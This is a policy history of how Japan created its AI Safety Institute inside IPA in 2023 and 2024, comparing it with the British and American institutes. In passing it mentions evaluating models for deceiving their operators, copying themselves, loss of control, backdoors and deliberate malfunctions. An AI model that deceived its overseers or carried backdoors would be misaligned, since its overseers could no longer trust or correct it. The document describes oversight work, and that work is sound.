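# Japan's preparations for an AI Safety Institute, late 2023

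## Japan's AI policy and the first safety institutes, May to early November 2023

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a public body that studies and drafts guidance on how to test whether AI systems are safe. It opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry, eight weeks after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it. The UK had launched the first such institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the US announced its own that same week. As chair of the G7, the group of seven large democracies, Japan had spent much of 2023 trying to get the other members to agree on what AI developers ought to do.

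### Who made AI policy in Tokyo

Japan had no general AI law in 2023. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AIに関する各国の対応* (2024), a white-paper survey of national responses to AI, describes the Japanese approach as "soft law", in which the government publishes guidance and relies on companies to follow it, whereas the European Union prefers binding rules. The ministry wrote guidelines for developing AI in 2017 and for using it in 2019. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, produced "human-centric" principles for the whole government in March 2019. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) followed in 2021 with advice to companies on putting those principles into practice. Companies that wanted to follow the government's guidance therefore had to consult documents from three government bodies.

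The spread of generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request, led Kishida's government to add a layer to its AI policymaking, starting with a meeting of officials. The Cabinet Office's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), a summary of the minutes, records a 25-minute meeting on 24 April of an AI Strategy Team under Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister. The team discussed precautions for using ChatGPT, ministries' plans for it, and preparations for the G7. Its membership list, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略チーム*, includes the Digital Agency, the government's cybersecurity centre, the foreign and education ministries and the privacy regulator, as well as METI, the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office's science and innovation secretariat.

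The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting at the prime minister's office on 11 May. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. The other seven members were three academics, a lawyer and three company heads. The Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) reports the members' differing opinions without naming the speakers. One member thought that well-designed binding rules need not hold back innovation and could make business more predictable. Another wanted soft law as far as possible. A third described a recent World Economic Forum meeting on generative AI, where some participants had called for systems to go through an approval process similar to the one for drugs before release.

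One remark in those minutes bears directly on the later institute. A member warned that Japan had no large language model of its own, and that safety standards based on observing other people's models as black boxes might do more harm than good to technology and business. The member proposed building a Japanese model at least as large as GPT-3, learning how it worked, and making policy from that experience. On this view, Japan would learn to judge AI by building it, with little role for a separate testing body.

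In written statements, the ministers present set out what their offices wanted from AI. METI promised computing power for Japanese companies willing to build large models. The communications ministry claimed responsibility for the G7 talks and offered the language research of an institute it oversees. Sanae Takaichi, the science minister, worried about weak research capacity and leaks of sensitive technology. None of them proposed a public body to test AI systems. Kishida told the officials' team to work on both the potential and the risks. According to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023), he wanted the results in time for the government's main economic policy paper in June.

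Later in May, the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* (both names are from the government's provisional English translation) called for "guardrails". Developers, providers and users would first assess risks themselves, and the government would join other parties in building a framework "as necessary". The document's only sentence on outside checks recommended that the government use third-party certification and auditing systems as references when revising its guidelines, in step with studies abroad. The risks listed were leaks of confidential data, crime, disinformation, cyber attacks, misuse in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. The list did not include loss of human control over AI, which would take up a good deal of time at Bletchley.

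Officials then began merging the ministries' separate AI guidelines into a single text for businesses, and the council saw an outline in September.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan was more ambitious abroad than at home. G7 digital ministers met in Takasaki in April 2023 and agreed that their countries' different AI rules should be able to work together. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group that would hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The leaders suggested governance, copyright and transparency among the topics. Ministers were to have help from the OECD, which does policy research for mostly rich countries, and from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body of governments and experts for which the OECD acts as secretariat.

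The OECD drafted a report on risks and opportunities over the summer. Ministers discussed it on 7 September and agreed on their priorities, including transparency, disinformation, intellectual property and privacy. The G7 published the main texts on 30 October. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI and a code of conduct that restates the principles as actions. They called on developers to commit to the code, ordered a wider policy framework by the end of the year, and said they looked forward to the summit at Bletchley two days later.

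The first of the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is to find, evaluate and reduce risks through a mix of "internal and independent external testing measures". These include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Developers should test in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, especially before release, and should keep technical records of what they did. They should also consider whether a system makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, whether it helps with cyber attacks, and whether it can copy itself or train other models. The code's list of risks also includes bias, disinformation and breaches of privacy, and is considerably broader than the list the Japanese council had drawn up in May.

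The code encourages companies to let users and third parties report weaknesses after a system's release, for instance through bounties. It says companies should publish a report for each significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations and the results of red teaming. Other actions cover securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), watermarking AI-generated content, and sharing information about incidents.

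All of this is voluntary guidance, and the code does not name the independent testers, give them a right of access to models, or set a standard that models must meet. The G7 governments promised only to "develop proposals" for monitoring whether companies kept their commitments. The code presents its actions as interim steps while governments work on more lasting rules.

The December framework did not fill that gap. On 1 December the communications minister, Junji Suzuki, chaired the AI part of an online meeting of G7 digital ministers. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023) lists the four elements of the Comprehensive Policy Framework they adopted: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and cooperation on particular projects. The projects were new. The framework also extended the principles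 from developers to everyone who provides or uses AI, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use and digital literacy.

In their statement that day, the G7 (2023) ministers expected the joint projects to support evaluation of two rather narrow things: techniques for tracing where content came from and labels that tell users a machine made it. The projects were to include work at a forthcoming GPAI centre in Tokyo, which Japan planned to use for research and analysis on generative AI. The work plan for 2024 again promised a proposal on monitoring, along with a website listing the companies committed to the code, but it did not include a national or international testing body.

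In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa call the framework the first policy package of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed, and a promising sign of alignment. That seems a fair judgement of the diplomacy, since seven governments and the EU had gone from a sentence in a communiqué to an agreed code in about five months. On testing, though, the G7 had set out what developers should do but left them to find someone to check that they did it.

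### Japan at Bletchley Park

The British summit, on 1 and 2 November, focused on "frontier AI", the most capable systems of the day and those about to follow, and on how governments could learn what such systems were able to do. The Japanese communications ministry's white paper describes the talks as distinctive because they went beyond the familiar ethics of rights and fairness to the prevention of serious and even catastrophic harm.

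Kishida attended the AI Safety Summit online from his office on 2 November (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). *「広島ＡＩプロセスに関するＧ７首脳声明」の発出* (2023), a slide from the following week by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that he used the leaders' session to present the Hiroshima process, including the statement of 30 October, as part of Japan's outreach to countries outside the G7. The Japan Times (2023) also reported that he referred to the G7 statement.

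The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sent Takuo Komori, a parliamentary vice-minister, to the ministerial sessions in person. Its *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023) records his contribution to the debate as a description of VoiceTra, a translation app from a Japanese public research institute. He also held talks with British, Italian, American and Australian counterparts. The only topic the ministry specifies from those talks is the future of the Hiroshima process, and its account does not mention safety testing. Both men, then, used the summit largely to promote work that Japan already had under way.

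Japan nevertheless backed a new plan there for testing the next generation of AI models. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on it at a meeting with ten AI companies, none of them Japanese, on 2 November. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which lists Japan as a participant, governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. The main duty fell on the country where a company develops its model. Countries where people only use the model remained responsible for protecting their citizens, and could expect to receive test results where it was safe to share them. Because no Japanese frontier developer took part, Japan was for the time being mostly a country that used the models.

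In the same statement, governments made the pledge that matters most for what Japan did next. They said that they planned to invest in their own ability to test AI systems and study their safety, "depending on their circumstances". This soft wording did not oblige anyone to found an institute. The host's version was firmer. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that countries "committed" to state-led evaluation, though it keeps the words about circumstances. Axios noted at the time, in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), that the agreement was non-binding and that nobody had said which models would be tested, or when.

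### What an AI safety institute was meant to be

The UK had an institution ready to announce because it had started earlier. In April 2023 it created a Frontier AI Taskforce and began hiring researchers, and on 2 November it renamed the taskforce's research side the AI Safety Institute. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the institute three functions.

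The first function is to evaluate advanced AI systems. Staff would examine whether a system could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a weapon, what harm it might do to society through bias or manipulation, and how well its safeguards withstood attack. They would also test for abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The second is research, partly because the science of evaluation was immature and tests could miss some of a system's abilities. The third is to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Competition law and trade secrets limit what rival firms can tell one another, and the paper suggests that the institute could act as a trusted go-between.

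There are two arguments for having the state test AI models. Most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, that only governments hold.

The institute's powers were modest, however. It was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. Its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests, and it took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its access to models depended on pledges from the companies. But it had an initial £100 million for the taskforce, a conditional promise to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year to the end of the decade, and priority use of new public supercomputers.

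The American plan put more weight on standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed the new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments for researchers to test systems. It would also support the work assigned to the department by President Biden's executive order on AI, signed earlier that week. The department said the institute would work with similar bodies in allied countries, and named the British institute, the only other one at the time.

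The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes a two-sentence statement in which Japan's government thanks the UK for holding the summit, "welcomes the UK initiative" and looks forward to working with the UK and others on AI safety. The press release presents this as backing for the institute, but the statement committed Japan to nothing in particular. By then the UK had agreed partnerships with only two governments: the US, through the new US institute, and Singapore. Singapore's minister named the agency that would do the work and said it would build tools to evaluate frontier models.

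## From the summit to Kishida's announcement, November and December 2023

The AI Strategy Council met on 7 November, five days after the Bletchley summit. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record no suggestion that Japan should have its own safety institute. Kishida announced one six weeks later. In between, the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published a request for such a body, and two newspapers reported that the government was planning it. The public record does not show who first raised the idea inside the government.

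### The council of 7 November

Kishida did not attend the 40-minute meeting, whose agenda covered the Hiroshima process, guidelines for companies, training data, skills, and the AI spending in an economic package. The cabinet had approved the package on 2 November, and its AI measures covered computing power, data, the development of Japanese models and the use of AI in medicine. In a written statement, Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the economy minister, cited the summit and President Biden's executive order as signs that governments everywhere were debating how to govern AI. He wanted rules that balanced innovation and discipline, and opposed imposing uniform regulation in advance.

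The part of the discussion most closely related to the later institute was about enforcement. METI and the communications ministry were still drafting their merged guidance for companies, the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. The Cabinet Office's paper for the meeting, *AI事業者ガイドライン等の行動規範の履行確保及びAI利用の促進の検討について（案）*, lists ways to get companies to follow the guidelines. Developers might declare their own compliance, obtain a certificate from a third party or submit to an outside audit. They might also exchange information with the government about safety and vulnerabilities, and the makers of very large systems might have to disclose more. In risky fields such as finance, energy, transport and medicine, officials would check whether existing laws and industry rules were enough. The government could also use its own purchasing to favour trustworthy AI, but the list does not include a public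 body to test models.

Certification got the most attention. Jiji Press' *生成AI学習、国のデータ提供 来春にも開発企業へ* (2023) reported the next morning that the government would consider setting up a third-party certification scheme for developers. At the council, however, one unnamed member doubted how much a certificate would prove. The member liked the idea of making companies' governance visible, but pointed to recent incidents at firms that held the PrivacyMark, a Japanese certificate for handling personal data. Auditors have a limited ability to check a model for bias, and if the system keeps learning, the audit soon goes out of date. The member did not want certificates to imply that somebody had approved a model as a whole, or formal checklists to add costs for only superficial compliance.

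Another member said that companies had begun connecting AI services to one another, so a firm could go from user to provider without noticing. Services from approved companies might still cause problems when combined. Foreign developers were a different problem because their Japanese offices largely follow instructions from headquarters, and one member thought transparency might eventually have to be required by law. These are serious objections to certification, and they apply equally to a state institute that judges models.

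There was also disagreement about which AI the policy should cover. One member noted that the Hiroshima process and the British summit focused on highly advanced, high-risk systems, while the Japanese guidelines and talks at the United Nations covered a wider range. The member asked for the international and domestic discussions to be consistent with each other. This mattered for any future institute because a copy of the British one would deal with a handful of frontier models, most of them foreign, while a body meant to support the guidelines would also have to consider ordinary business software. The question was still partly open a year later, when AISI Japan said in slides that it would set its scope "flexibly" in light of global trends.

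In the last and most general comment on these items, a member said that other countries were moving fast and that the council, which had so far published only a tentative summary of the issues, should publish something that went a step further. Hideki Murai, by then deputy chief cabinet secretary, repeated the phrase in his closing remarks but did not say what the further step might be. He cited the American executive order and technical developments, and said he hoped to gather the members again before the end of the year to hear their views on new issues.

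### The LDP asks for an institute

The LDP was more specific. Its project team on AI met seven times between 8 November and 7 December, often with officials present. According to the list of meetings in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the Cabinet Office briefed the team on the American executive order on 8 November. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the government's council, spoke to the team on 28 November. The next day, the Cabinet Office and the government's cybersecurity centre explained British guidelines on developing AI systems securely.

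On 14 December the party's digital policy headquarters issued an urgent proposal, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023). It praised the government's quick work on the Hiroshima process, then argued that the world was already looking beyond rule-making. As evidence, it cited the British summit, the two new institutes, the executive order, and the security guidelines, which agencies from 18 countries had adopted.

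The party wanted the government to create, without delay, an AI safety research institute that would span the ministries and bring in specialists in national security, cybersecurity and AI. The institute should build close ties with its British and American counterparts, draw up standards, research AI safety and train people to handle AI governance. The proposal was two sentences long and did not suggest a host or a size. It also did not ask the institute to test models, which was the British institute's first job.

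The party also called for enough money for AI policy in general, and for more technical work on cybersecurity and disinformation. It wanted full-time staff for the secretariat of the AI Strategy Team, whose members all also had jobs in their own ministries. Finally, it asked the government to work towards legislation requiring companies to follow the new guidelines. This went further than the Cabinet Office's November paper, which had put certification and audit first.

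### Two newspaper reports

Nikkei Asia reported on 15 December that the government planned to set up a new body in the coming year and would probably announce it at the council later that month. Best of AI's *ChatGPT, other AI to be studied for military risk* (2023), a summary of the article, describes a body more concerned with security than the LDP's. It would study, among other things, whether people could divert civilian AI to military use. It would focus on advanced products before their release and employ specialists from the private sector. Nikkei connected the plan with the G7's call for outside testing. The Yomiuri Shimbun followed late on 16 December, under a headline about a new AI safety organisation that would cooperate with the American and British ones.

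Nikkei was right about where Kishida would announce the institute, which suggests that its reporter had a source who knew the government's plans. Nikkei's account of the institute's work is harder to confirm, because Kishida said almost nothing about it.

### The council of 21 December

The council met at the prime minister's office at 9 a.m. on 21 December, for 25 minutes. The Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) lists two agenda items. One was the Hiroshima process and the draft AI Guidelines for Business, and the other was the council's work for 2024. The institute does not appear in the agenda or in the titles of the papers. Both ministries responsible for the guidelines had changed ministers since the November meeting.

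The ministers talked mostly about building AI. Sanae Takaichi, the science minister, said the supplementary budget passed on 29 November contained about ¥300 billion for AI, and that the government would soon finish its draft budget for the next fiscal year. The economy minister, Ken Saito, promised more computing power and support for Japanese models. The communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, offered developers Japanese-language training data. The education minister, Masahito Moriyama, came closest to the subject of the institute when he promised to contribute to AI safety work.

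Most of the members' comments were about the draft guidelines, which they praised warmly. The draft covers everyone from developers to business users and sets out ten principles, including safety, transparency and human control. One member worried that companies would not know what to do with such a long document, but liked its division into a main text and annexes, which officials could update easily. Another wanted worked examples, because a company could not tell from the draft what "transparency" or "appropriate" use required of it. A third asked for checks on whether the guidelines had any effect.

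One member said that the work of the GPAI centre planned for Tokyo, and of various new research bodies, would be valuable for cooperation with other countries. The member may have known about the institute, but could also have meant other bodies. At the end of the month, The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government to Establish Organization Specialized in 'AI Risk Research'* reported a separate plan for research into the risks of AI in Japanese.

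Kishida spoke last. He reviewed the Hiroshima process and promised a final version of the guidelines by March. He said that international awareness of AI safety was rising and that Britain and the United States had created bodies to research it. Japan, he said, also needed a body to work with them, research ways to evaluate AI safety and draw up standards. The government would therefore set up an AI Safety Institute, aiming for January.

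Kishida's reasons were the example of two allies and a general rise in concern. He did not mention a particular danger, a gap in Japanese law or the LDP's proposal. Nor did he say which ministry or agency would host the institute, how many people it would employ, how much it would cost or whether it would have any power over companies. He left open whether the institute would test models itself, since an organisation can study evaluation methods and write standards without access to unreleased models. He named no existing team to build on, whereas the British had built on their taskforce. He gave his officials less than six weeks to set up the institute, and they missed the deadline by a fortnight.

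The announcement was also low-key. The government's English note from that day, *AI Strategy Council* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023), mentions the Hiroshima process, the guidelines and "other matters", but not the institute.

### What only the press reported

Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* quotes Kishida on evaluation and standards. It adds that the institute would help develop software for assessing AI risks and would accredit AI companies, neither of which appears in his remarks in the minutes. Together with Nikkei's report, it depicts a fairly strong institute that would have a say in which companies were trustworthy and would see their models before public release.

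Kishida's vaguer description proved more accurate than the press report. Slides from February 2024 list the institute's work as studies of standards, checking tools, and AI and cybersecurity, along with guidance and international cooperation. The checking tools are reasonably close to the software in the press report, but the list does not include accreditation or military misuse. In April the LDP asked the institute only to examine how third-party certification might work. According to a JIPDEC lecture report, *AI 規制について* (2024), the institute's deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, told a seminar that July that it was not a regulator and gave technical support to the parts of government that were.

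Pre-release testing took even longer. Nikkei had described it as the focus of the new body, but two years later the LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) still set it as a goal. The party wanted AISI to become a place where developers worldwide would send frontier models for evaluation before release.

The press reports may have been right about what officials had in mind in December 2023. Accreditation, for example, follows naturally from the certification scheme that the Cabinet Office had suggested in November. Officials may have considered these functions and dropped them, or a source may have described hopes as plans, but the minutes do not show which.

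### Did the government act on the party's proposal?

The LDP later took some of the credit, writing in its April 2024 white paper that it had issued an urgent proposal in December and that the government had set up AISI in line with it. The party was proud that Japan's institute was the third in the world and the first in Asia.

The dates make this only just possible, since Kishida made his announcement seven days after the proposal. The party may have put its ideas to the government earlier, because the agenda of the project team's meeting on 7 December seems to include an item about submitting an LDP proposal. It is unclear from the agenda which proposal this was, and even 7 December was only two weeks before the announcement.

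Nikkei's report is the best evidence against the party's version. It appeared one day after the proposal, named the council as the probable occasion for the announcement, and described a focus the party had not asked for, on military misuse and unreleased products. Officials are unlikely to have developed these plans overnight. Murai had wanted a further council meeting since early November, and Japan had already backed the Bletchley pledge on testing. The timeline in AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025) omits the party and runs from the Hiroshima process through the British summit to Kishida's announcement.

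The party and the officials were most likely working on the same idea at the same time. They had been in the same meetings for weeks, reading about the same British and American initiatives. If so, the proposal was useful to Kishida because it showed that his party supported the plan, but it did not give him the idea.

AISI partly matched what the party had asked for. It worked across ministries (ten, along with five public agencies, by Hiramoto's count), had ties with the British and American institutes, and dealt with standards. But it was not quite the research institute the party had requested, since AISI said in its December 2024 slides that it "is not an R&D organization".

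Kishida and Matsuo differed most on the law. Kishida told the council on 21 December only that the government would consider how to secure compliance with the guidelines, in light of international trends. Matsuo's list of tasks for 2024, *AI戦略会議の今後の課題（案）*, went slightly further. It suggested looking at concrete measures, including changes to the legal framework, and at ways to make developers of advanced AI disclose safety information. Neither man gave the new institute a role in enforcement.

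The guidelines went out for public comment from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and the ministries published them on 19 April, according to their outline, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). They remained voluntary. Meanwhile, four lawyers and a law professor in a working group of the LDP's project team drafted a framework for legislation aimed at frontier models, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). One of the lawyers also sat on the government's council. For a while the government also moved toward legislation. The Japan News' *Japanese government drafts basic AI regulation policies* (2024) reported in May that it would consider legally requiring disclosure from major developers.

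By January 2025 the plan was milder. Jiji Press' *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025) describes a bill that would let the government investigate serious abuses, advise the companies responsible and publish their names, but not fine them or order them to improve. The minutes of the council's fourteenth meeting, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), show that the resulting AI law was on the agenda on 2 June 2025, almost eighteen months after the LDP had asked for an institute and a law in the same short document.

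## Why the institute was placed inside IPA

Kishida announced the institute without saying who would run it. Kenji Hiramoto, AISI's deputy director, gave the only official reason on the public record for choosing IPA, at a seminar five months after the institute opened. Other reasons are plausible but inferred from IPA's work, the alternatives and the short deadline.

### IPA and its Digital Infrastructure Center

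IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of Japanese public body that is legally separate from the ministries but carries out public tasks under their supervision. METI supervises it together with the Digital Agency, which runs the government's own digital projects. IPA has more than 600 specialists, according to February 2025 slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). Its units include an Information Security Center, a centre for digital skills and the Digital Infrastructure Center, which works on software and data engineering, systems for sharing data between organisations, and AI. IPA also publishes standards for the digital skills that companies should expect of their staff. Most of this work is closer to writing guidance for business than to running experiments on AI models.

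The Digital Infrastructure Center became AISI's secretariat. Hiramoto, the center's director, became AISI's secretary general in February 2024 and also its deputy director in April, while keeping his job at IPA. He had previously worked for both of IPA's supervisors. According to the biography in JIPDEC's lecture report, he advised METI on information technology from 2008 and led data strategy at the Digital Agency from 2021, before moving to IPA in July 2023.

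AISI describes itself in its slides as a "virtual organization". The participating ministries decide what the government wants from it, while IPA provides its office and pays its staff.

### When the government named IPA

The earliest known document to name IPA as host is METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a joint release with the Cabinet Office and IPA on 14 February, the day the institute opened. A minister may have named IPA earlier, at a press conference or in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Officials had certainly made the decision before 14 February, because the release names a director and the participating ministries and gives a provisional list of tasks.

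The release cites growing international interest in AI safety as the reason Japan wanted an institute, but does not explain why it belonged in IPA. The closest it comes is METI's promise to contribute the knowledge and networks it had built up through IPA and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large research institute that METI also oversees. That promise would have equally supported placing the new institute in AIST.

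### The other possible hosts

The government is not known to have published a comparison of possible hosts, so the list of alternatives is partly a reconstruction. The most ambitious option was a new public body. Japan creates each incorporated administrative agency through a separate law, and Kishida had allowed less than six weeks to set up the institute. He also announced it while the government was finishing its draft budget for the fiscal year starting in April, which left little time to find money for a new agency.

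The Cabinet Office could have run the institute itself. This would have put the testers next to the people making AI policy, much as in Britain, and the Cabinet Office could coordinate ministries in a way that IPA, an agency under two of them, could not. But the Cabinet Office's science and innovation secretariat is a policy office, without IPA's hundreds of technical staff. The Cabinet Office kept the policy role, through the liaison council, and left the daily work to IPA.

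AIST was the closest Japanese equivalent to NIST, the American institute's host, because it includes the national measurement laboratory and was already active in international AI standards. When asked at his seminar how AISI's work related to AIST's, Hiramoto said the two met often, according to JIPDEC's record of the questions. He said that standards do not spread by themselves and that AISI could help with tools, trials and more practical guidelines. He wanted Japan to use its resources as "one team". His answer describes a sensible division of labour but does not explain why AISI was placed in IPA rather than AIST.

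The other candidates belonged to other ministries. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), under the communications ministry, held the Japanese-language data that the ministry was about to offer to AI developers. The education ministry had RIKEN, a large scientific research institute, and the National Institute of Informatics (NII). According to the minutes of 21 December, the education minister planned to use both to build up Japanese AI and train researchers.

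Nine days later, Japanese media reported a plan for a safety group at NII. According to The Asia Business Daily's account of the reports, the group would start around April 2024 with about 20 members, including large language model researchers. They would study whether generative AI gives false information and how the content of its training data creates risks, then share the results with AI developers and universities. The government was worried about misinformation and copyright infringement. Japanese media also worried that the country might produce poor AI if it pressed ahead with a Japanese-language system without understanding the risks.

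This plan resembles a research laboratory more than AISI ever did. The article suggests that officials expected some of the technical research to happen outside Kishida's institute. If so, they had less need for a host with its own AI researchers. But the article does not mention the institute, and nothing shows that officials saw the NII group as a rival to it.

### The official reason, and the likely ones

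At the seminar on 22 July 2024, Hiramoto said that one reason for placing the secretariat in IPA was that IPA already had a security centre whose research covered AI, and that some staff now worked for both the centre and the secretariat. He was answering a question about whether the risks of AI differed from those of ordinary computer systems. He thought there was almost no difference, and that many AI risks could be handled in the same way as conventional ones, with additions for problems specific to AI, such as whether a generated image can fool face recognition.

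This is a good reason if most AI risk is ordinary computer risk, which an agency that studies software vulnerabilities is well suited to handle. The agency is a less obvious choice if the main concern is what the most capable models could help people do, or might do without instructions, which the British institute was built to study. Hiramoto told the same audience that AISI had read about the danger of general-purpose AI running out of control but had not yet taken any concrete action on it, though he expected this to be necessary in future.

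His wording ("one of the reasons") implies that there were others, most likely speed. IPA could lend staff, offices and a director for the secretariat without waiting for a new law, and AISI opened eight weeks after the announcement. But Hiramoto dated the start of full operations to April and counted only 25 or 26 staff in July.

Two Cabinet Office documents from 2026 support the inference about the law. *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a response to later LDP demands, and *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* both state that even adding the Cabinet Office as a joint supervisor of AISI's work would require legislation. Creating a new agency would presumably have required it too.

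Neutrality may also have counted in IPA's favour. NII and RIKEN were part of the national effort to develop AI, and a safety body inside either might have ended up judging its host's models. Choosing either would also have placed the institute under the education ministry, which, unlike METI, was not involved in the AI Guidelines for Business. AISI's first guides drew heavily on those guidelines. These are reasonable arguments for IPA, but no official is known to have made them.

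### How the design differed from the British and American ones

In March 2024 the Cabinet Office compared the three institutes in slides. The table below follows that comparison. The last two entries for Japan are marked because the slides don't include that information.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host or origin | Inside NIST | Expanded from a taskforce reporting to the prime minister | Inside IPA, with ten ministries and national research institutes taking part |
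| AI covered | Systems posing serious risks to national or economic security, health or safety | Systems with military as well as civilian uses, or usable in cyber attacks | Not limited to generative AI or large general-purpose models (provisional) |
| Who tests | Developers, with guidelines and tools from NIST | Developers, with the institute's guidelines and tools, and the institute itself | Not stated; AISI studies standards and methods |
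| Duties on companies | To report test results and countermeasures | None listed | None listed |

Japan's AISI had a broader scope than the British and American institutes but a vaguer job. The other two each focused on a type of dangerous system and had some way of getting test results. AISI could in principle examine any AI, including ordinary business software, but the slides gave it no models to test and required no company to share information with it.

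The slides slightly overstate the strength of the foreign institutes. The American reporting duty came from President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the British institute's access to models depended on the companies' cooperation. Even so, the British institute, unlike AISI, was expected to examine models itself.

According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), Britain put its institute inside a ministry so that the same organisation could decide on policy and technology. The European Commission also kept its AI law and the promotion of AI in one team. In Japan, by contrast, the Cabinet Office and the ministries set the policy, and AISI carried out studies on that basis.

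### A support body

Hiramoto described AISI to the seminar as a backstage organisation that helps the public and private sectors with their own work. When asked whether AISI would issue instructions to companies that ignored voluntary guidelines, he said there was no plan to do so. Warnings and regulation would remain with the ministry in charge of each industry, under that industry's existing laws. If AISI came across a new risk while collecting cases, it would add the risk to a checklist.

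If a hospital bought a faulty diagnostic system, on Hiramoto's description, AISI could collect the case and improve its guidance, but only the responsible ministry could take action against the supplier. One advantage of this arrangement is that companies may speak more openly to a body that cannot punish them. Another is that a ministry that already regulates medicine or finance knows more about those fields than a small group at IPA. The disadvantage is that AISI had no leverage if a developer refused to show it a model.

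AISI was not a laboratory, as Hiramoto (2024) noted in *241205AI safety initiative in Japan*, so the research was supposed to come from others. In August 2024 AISI signed a partnership agreement with AIST, NICT, RIKEN, NII and IPA itself to conduct joint studies and publish the results in Japan and abroad.

In its innovation strategy of June 2024, which Hiramoto quoted in a keynote talk, the government called AISI the central institution for AI safety and wanted it to train and recruit specialists and bring together advanced technical knowledge. This was an ambitious role for an organisation that had neither researchers nor authority over the institutes that employed them.

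### How the choice worked out

AISI's size was not unusual at first. In July 2024 Hiramoto compared his 25 or 26 people with about 60 at the EU's AI Office and 30 to 40 at the other institutes. By January 2025 AISI had about 30, including part-timers. The status report described a worldwide shortage of AI specialists, made worse by restrictions on the treatment of civil servants. It also described the governance structure as "multi-layered and difficult to be flexible and agile", because many agencies took part, each with its own rules for handling information. Both problems follow at least partly from building AISI out of existing public bodies.

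Then the British institute grew and AISI did not. The Cabinet Office's slides of April 2026 give these figures, some of them from earlier years:

| | Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts at IPA or RIKEN | More than 200, of whom 90 were experts | About 30 |
| Staff target | 60, then 100 | 300 | 80 |
| Funding | ¥380 million (2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million at the start, about ¥20 billion | $10 million in 2024, about ¥1.5 billion |

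The Cabinet Office concluded that AISI had overwhelmingly fewer people and less money than the British and American institutes, but its own figures show a large gap in staff only with the British one. The American institute was about as small as AISI and also belonged to an existing agency, yet according to the same slides it had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. A small staff and a host agency were therefore not enough to prevent an institute from getting access to frontier models. Having more money and being in the same country as the developers probably helped the American institute.

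The Cabinet Office wrote that AISI lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or test models itself. It also wrote that AISI had not become a command centre for the national research institutes and only used their output. For example, NII had created datasets for making Japanese language models safer, and AISI gave them to other countries under its own name. AISI also published an automatic testing tool that NEC and others had built under contract. According to the Cabinet Office, AISI produced only guides for companies because it lacked people and money.

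The Cabinet Office noted that AISI did not check models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' thinking. This criticism is especially awkward for Hiramoto's account of why IPA was chosen. The security centre had been of some use, since AISI had a security team and had published surveys of AI threats with IPA, but surveying threats is very different from finding a backdoor in a model.

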